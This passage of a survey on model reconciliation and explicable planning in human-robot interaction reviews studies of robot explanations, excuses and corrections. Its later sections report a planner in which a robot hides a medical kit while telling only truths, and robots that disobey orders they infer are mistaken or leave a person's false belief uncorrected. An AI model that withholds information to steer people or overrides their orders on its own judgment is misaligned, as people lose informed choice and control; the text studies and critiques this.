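This approach also rules out less in advance, because with finite weights every combination of the listed facts has some probability. A surprising answer from the person could therefore still change the robot's estimate. But the robot and the person must still share a vocabulary, and the weights can be badly wrong. If the robot is 99.3 per cent sure that the person knows about the corridor, it will probably not mention the corridor, just as if it were certain.

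Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the agent has the weights from the start, and leave learning them to future work. For their experiments, they made the listener's model by deleting and altering statements in the agent's model, then assigned the weights at random. On planning problems, their program found an explanation within 500 seconds in 28 of 37 cases when they had deleted a tenth of the statements, and in 24 of 37 when they had deleted half. No people took part, so it is unknown whether weights estimated from a person's behaviour would be accurate enough to choose what to tell that person.

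## When should the agent change its own plan or model instead?

An explanation changes what the other party believes and leaves the agent's plan and model as they were. Caglar points out that research on model reconciliation treats the robot's model as the truth, so the robot's plan never needs to change. But the delivery robot that reports a locked side door may have a faulty sensor, and its explanation would then give the person a false belief. Even when the robot is right, explaining may be more trouble than taking a slightly worse route, and sometimes the route is the person's choice.

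### Doing what the person expects

Researchers call a plan explicable if it is close to what the person expects. The agent must be able to carry the plan out, but accepts that it may cost more than the best plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2018), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the agent mix the two approaches. It picks a plan π and a set of facts E to tell the person, so that π is optimal in the person's updated model, and minimises

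|E| + α × (C(π, M_A) − C\*(M_A))

Here |E| is the number of facts, the bracketed term is the plan's extra cost in the agent's own model, and α is the weight on that cost.

For the delivery robot, the hall takes 9 steps and the corridor 10. The person thinks the corridor takes 7 and expects the robot to take 5 steps through the side door, which is locked. If the robot mentions only the lock and takes the corridor, the total is 1 + α. If it also mentions the corridor's length and takes the hall, the total is 2. The corridor is therefore better when α is below 1. The robot has to mention the lock in either case, because it can't use the side door as the person expected.

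The agent can also leave some surprise unexplained. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, allow this by penalising a plan that looks worse than necessary to the person, instead of ruling it out. One way to write the full objective is

C(π, M_A) + c|E| + λ × (C(π, M_E′) − C\*(M_E′))

where c is the cost of telling the person one fact, M_E′ is the person's model after hearing the facts, and λ is the penalty for each step that seems unnecessary to them. The last three columns show the total for different values of c and λ.

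| Route and explanation | Real steps | Facts told | Steps that seem unnecessary | c = 0.5, λ = 5 | c = 3, λ = 5 | c = 3, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, explain lock and corridor | 9 | 2 | 0 | **10** | 15 | 15 |
| Corridor, explain lock | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10.5 | **13** | 13 |
| Hall, explain lock | 9 | 1 | 2 | 19.5 | 22 | 12.5 |
| Corridor, explain nothing | 10 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 10.5 |
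| Hall, explain nothing | 9 | 0 | 4 | 29 | 29 | **10** |

When explaining takes little effort, the robot should take its best route and explain it fully. When explaining takes a lot of effort and surprising the person matters, it should take the corridor. If surprise hardly matters, it should take the hall without explaining. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) also treats explanation and expected behaviour as complementary ways to keep a person's expectations in line with the robot's model.

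Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati tested their method in the 27-person search game from the previous section. On some maps, they replaced the robot's best route with the one the person would expect, or with a compromise between the two.

| Robot's plan | Average facts needed to justify it | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
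| What the person expects | None | 16 |

When the robot did what people expected, its plan cost was almost three times that of its best plan, but people asked for explanations much less often. The compromise plan made explanations shorter, but people asked about it roughly as often as about the robot's best plan, because both looked wrong on people's maps.

These results are rough. Only 25 of the plans were compromises, and the paper's counts add up to 447 plans, although 27 people with 12 maps each could have seen at most 324. People also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, so a single value of α is unlikely to suit everyone.

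To make an explicable plan, the agent needs a good estimate of M_E, the person's model of the agent. Watching the person isn't enough to learn M_E. As Sreedharan and colleagues note in their 2024 book, a person's past behaviour is evidence about their own model of the task (M_B), which may differ from the model they attribute to the robot. An explicable plan can also leave a false belief in place. If the robot takes the corridor without comment, a person who sees it may send the next robot the same way.

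### Plans that explain themselves

A plan can include remarks among its actions. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues build a planning model with two copies of every fact, one for the robot and one for the person. The robot may perform an action only if its preconditions hold in both copies. Telling the person that a passage is clear changes only the person's copy, but ordinary actions can change both. For example, if the person sees the robot open a door, they learn that it was unlocked, so the robot doesn't have to tell them.

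Epistemic planning covers beliefs as well as facts. In its most general form it is undecidable, meaning no program can solve every problem. This version is no harder than ordinary planning, but only because it makes strong assumptions. The person must have a definite belief about every fact, the robot must know all those beliefs, and neither may reason about further levels of belief. The method therefore handles false beliefs but assumes no modelling error.

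In one example, a robot crosses a damaged building while a commander follows its progress. The commander wrongly thinks that one passage on the robot's best route is on fire, that a passage on another route is clear, and that a certain door is locked. Most actions carry a penalty of 10, and going through a door carries 20.

| | Best route | Route through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the robot's actions | 80 | 100 |
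| Remarks needed | 2 | 1 |
| Total if a remark costs 1 | 82 | 101 |
| Total if a remark costs 100 | 280 | 200 |

When the penalty for making a remark is low, the robot takes its best route and corrects the commander about both passages. When the penalty is above 20, it goes through the door instead, and opening the door corrects the commander's belief that it was locked. If the robot is also allowed to look inefficient, it goes through the door without any remark. It can't take its best route without a remark, because the commander would think that plan impossible, not just slow.

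The researchers compared this approach, which plans remarks and actions together, with a faster, approximate version of the earlier method that searches through possible models. The new approach solved 39 of the 75 problems within the time limit, and the earlier one solved 22. No people took part, so the tests don't show whether observers draw the conclusions the planner expects from what they see.

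### Help that people notice

People who aren't expecting help may not realise they have received it. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) gives the example of a commander who needs a medical kit but doesn't know which room it is in. A robot that knows where the kit is can carry it to a nearby room, but if the commander doesn't find out, she will still search the whole floor.

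Their planner follows three rules. The robot's actions must make it easier for the person to reach their goal, the person must be able to recognise this, and the plan must account for the time the person spends waiting and following what the robot does. In the example, the robot puts the kit in a wagon, shows the commander what is inside, and leaves the wagon in the room.

The third rule requires a compromise between reducing the person's work and keeping the joint plan short. In one simulated search, a person needed 15 steps alone. The robot could reduce this to 3 steps with a 14-step joint plan, or to 5 steps with an 8-step joint plan. Someone in a hurry might prefer the second plan, even though it leaves them more to do.

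In a study with 31 people, only 6 thought the robot was helping when it moved the kit without showing it, compared with 25 when it showed them the wagon's contents. In another scenario with 27 people, the number who recognised the robot's help rose from 6 to 24 when it announced that four rooms were empty. People also rated both tasks as much easier when the robot communicated. But the display and the announcement gave them information about where to look, which would itself make the tasks easier, so the ratings don't show that recognising help has a benefit of its own.

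### Saying what would have to change

The person who sent the delivery robot may just want it to use the side door, rather than explain why it didn't. In planning research, an "excuse" is a statement of what would have to be different for a plan to work, such as "I could go that way if someone unlocked the door."

*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) introduced the idea of an excuse for robots that can't find a plan. An excuse is a change to the starting situation that would make the task possible. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot in the living room to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. The program searches for changes that would let the robot do the task. It can't simply assume that the table is already tidy, because an excuse that assumes the goal is useless.

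The program ranks excuses higher when they avoid unnecessary changes and identify underlying causes. Suppose the robot could unlock the door itself if the key were in the living room. The missing key is then a better excuse than the locked door. Among the good excuses, it picks the one whose changes have the lowest estimated cost.

Excuses can also reveal mistakes in the agent's model. Göbelbecker and colleagues developed the method partly because their household robot's sensors often failed, for instance by missing an object on a table. When a robot says it could bring a cup if there were one on the table, a person who can see one there knows that the robot's model needs correcting.

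An excuse doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did, however, and an explanation doesn't tell the person how to get what they want. Caglar therefore combines them. Let π_A be the agent's plan and π_B the plan the person prefers. The agent looks for a set of facts E and a set of changes ζ such that:

- π_A is optimal in M_E + E, so the person understands the agent's choice.
- π_B is optimal in both M_A + ζ and M_E + E + ζ, so the changes would make the person's plan the best one, and the person can see why.

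Sometimes the combined message has to include more than the two separate ones. Suppose a robot avoids door B because it is locked, and the corridor beyond is dark. To explain its route, the robot only needs to say that the door is locked and that it can't open locked doors. But for the person's route to work, someone would have to unlock the door and turn on the corridor lights. The robot must therefore add that it can't move in the dark, or the person won't know why the lights matter. If nobody can make the necessary changes, no such combined message exists.

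Caglar tested the idea on 90 people, who watched videos of a robot arm moving blocks. In one video, the robot swapped two pairs of blocks when one swap seemed enough. Depending on their group, people heard that the robot could have done it in one swap if a certain block were lighter, that the block was too heavy for it to lift, or both. In the other video, the robot failed its task because it couldn't pick up a transparent block. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

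| | Excuse only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how to make this robot" do what I want | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Clarity | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Workload | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

People who received both were significantly more confident that they knew how to change the robot's behaviour than either of the other groups. They also found the answer clearer than people who heard only the excuse (p = 0.002) and, less certainly, than people who heard only the explanation (p = 0.057). The groups didn't differ significantly in satisfaction, trust or workload.

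The combined message did better than the excuse on the first question, even though both contained the change that people needed to make. Caglar suggests that people find it harder to use such information when they don't know the reason for it. But participants only rated their understanding and never tried to change what the robot did. The analysis also seems to have treated each person's two ratings as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

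### Letting the person correct the agent

An excuse suggests changes to the world, but sometimes only the agent's model is wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* describes a robot arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. The user might ask, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" A language model then compares the question with the robot's records to find where they differ. It checks whether the records include this kind of object, whether the action is already possible, whether the robot has detected the object, and whether a precondition is missing.

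The robot explains what it finds, and the user can disagree. If the robot says it can't put something in the microwave because the door is closed, the user can reply that the door is open, and the system changes that fact in the robot's model. If the robot hasn't detected a cup, a second model searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view.

The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times.

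| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Explaining that the robot hasn't detected an object | 100% |
| Explaining which precondition is missing | 78.8% |
| The same, with a dictionary of unusual object names | 92.4% |
| Suggesting how to recover | 78.1% |

The dictionary helped because the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took to mean a bag. A model given only the camera image and the question did considerably worse on every task, so the system needs access to the robot's records. The study didn't test the system with users. Users can correct only facts about the present scene, and teaching the robot a new skill or a new kind of object still requires an expert.

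The system lets the user make the final decision. If the camera image doesn't confirm that the cup is there, the robot can still add it to its model, using a position the user provides by steering the arm. This makes sense when the user is sitting next to the cup. But a user who misremembers whether the microwave is open can just as easily give the robot a false belief.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process in which neither the robot nor the person has to start with a correct model. If the person does something unexpected, the robot asks why. A language model then determines which of them is missing a fact, and the robot either updates its own model or tells the person. The process ends when each can predict the other's behaviour closely enough.

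This is still a proposal without results, and its planned experiment avoids the hardest case, in which the parties' beliefs contradict each other. Each party starts with facts that are true but incomplete, so they can combine everything they know. Combining beliefs doesn't help if one party believes the door is open and the other believes it is closed. The parties could also learn to predict each other perfectly while sharing the same mistake.

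### When disagreement is a sign of the agent's own error

An agent can look for signs that its model is wrong in how often it disagrees with people, even if no one tells it so. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders, then decides whether to obey. They prove that if the person sometimes gives poor orders, the best such robot does better on average than one that always obeys. This holds only if the robot's model of the person is correct.

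In simulations, a robot whose model left out some things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the one that always obeyed. A designer who isn't sure what people care about should therefore include too many things they might care about rather than too few.

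A robot may disobey an order because its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose it can bring a small, light mug, a medium one, or a large, heavy one, and assumes that people care only about size and weight. If both increase in equal steps from one mug to the next, the medium mug is never the single best choice, however much the person likes or dislikes size and weight. So if someone orders the medium mug because they like its colour, the robot treats the order as a mistake.

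Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. The robot obeys for a trial period, such as the first ten orders.
2. After each order, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action given those preferences.
3. If the answer is "no" more than occasionally, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and continues to obey.
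4. Otherwise, it starts to act on what it has inferred from all the orders together.

The test works because a single order is very easy to explain. If the robot can't find any preferences that explain it, the problem is probably the robot's list of possible preferences. In simulations, a robot that used the test did better than one without it when the model was incomplete, and just as well when the model was complete.

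The method assumes that the person giving orders knows what each option is like. Someone who confuses two mugs could also give orders that no preferences explain. The robot would then conclude that its own model was incomplete and keep carrying out the mistaken orders. Like a low β, the test can indicate that something is wrong, but not whose belief is wrong. Obeying also has to be safe during the trial period.

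### Who should adjust?

If the parties disagree about a fact, the one with better evidence should usually persuade the other. Suppose the delivery robot's sensor indicates that the side door is locked, and the sensor is right 90 per cent of the time. The person says the door is open, and people are right about this 80 per cent of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the two sources err independently, the odds that the door is locked are

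(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 2.25

which is a probability of 0.69. Going to the door takes 5 steps if it is open. If it is locked, the robot wastes 4 steps before taking the hall, for a total of 13. Trying the door therefore takes 0.31 × 5 + 0.69 × 13 ≈ 10.5 steps on average, so the robot should take the hall and explain why. But if the person has just tried the handle and is 95 per cent reliable, the probability falls to 0.32 and the average to 7.6 steps. The robot should then trust the person and try the door.

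If the robot can find out for certain with one extra step, perhaps by asking someone near the door, it should do that in both cases. The averages then become 8.8 and 7.3 steps. Checking is even more valuable when a mistake could hurt someone.

Better evidence doesn't settle a disagreement about goals. The robot may know more about locks than the person does, but the person knows better whether they would rather wait for a delivery than wake the caretaker to unlock a door. The robot can tell them what each option involves and let them choose, unless someone else could be harmed or the person isn't fit to decide. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if the car is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

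| Situation | What should usually change |
|---|---|
| The agent has better evidence, and the person's mistake matters | The person's model, through an explanation |
| The agent has better evidence, but explaining costs more than a slightly worse plan | The agent's plan |
| The person has better evidence | The agent's model |
| Neither has good evidence, and a mistake would be serious | Nothing until they have checked |
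| They agree on the facts but the person wants another outcome | The agent's plan, or the world if the person can change it |

To use this table, the agent has to judge its own reliability as well as the person's. An agent that is too sure of its own model will put most disagreements in the first two rows.

### Steering people and giving in to them

An agent that can change what people believe can also use that ability to get them to do what it wants. Kulkarni and colleagues' planner chooses what to hide as well as what to reveal. In their second scenario, the commander has to find all the medical kits on the floor. The robot collects both kits, leaves one in a room, tells her that the other rooms are empty, and takes the second kit away. Everything it tells her is true, and her search is much shorter, but she doesn't know about the second kit, which she might have wanted.

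The planner counts this as help because it reduces the effort her task takes in the robot's model. If that model is wrong about why she wants the kits, she has no way of finding out. The study participants found the task easier with this kind of help, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether they would have approved of what the robot left out.

One safeguard would be to ask whether the person would still accept the plan if they knew everything the agent knows. Monotonic explanations pass this test, because no further fact from the agent's model can undo them. The commander's case would probably fail it. It also matters who sets the agent's penalty for speaking. In the damaged building, raising the penalty for a remark from 1 to 100 made the robot leave one of the commander's false beliefs uncorrected.

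An agent can also make the opposite mistake and give in too easily. An explicable plan, which matches what a person expects, can be based on that person's false belief. A robot that always accepts corrections can come to hold false beliefs itself. Coding agents that followed flawed instructions literally didn't benefit from obeying them. Sometimes an agent can avoid the problem by doing what the person meant, as the Lunar Lander assistant did, but only if it knows how the person misunderstands the controls.

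Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are more reliable. This advice is sensible when an order is easy to undo, but less convincing when someone asks for help crossing a floor they don't know is covered in oil. In most everyday cases, the agent can obey and disagree at the same time. The kitchen robot can open the left cupboard as asked and mention that the cups are now in the right one. If the robot is wrong, the person loses a few seconds and can correct it.
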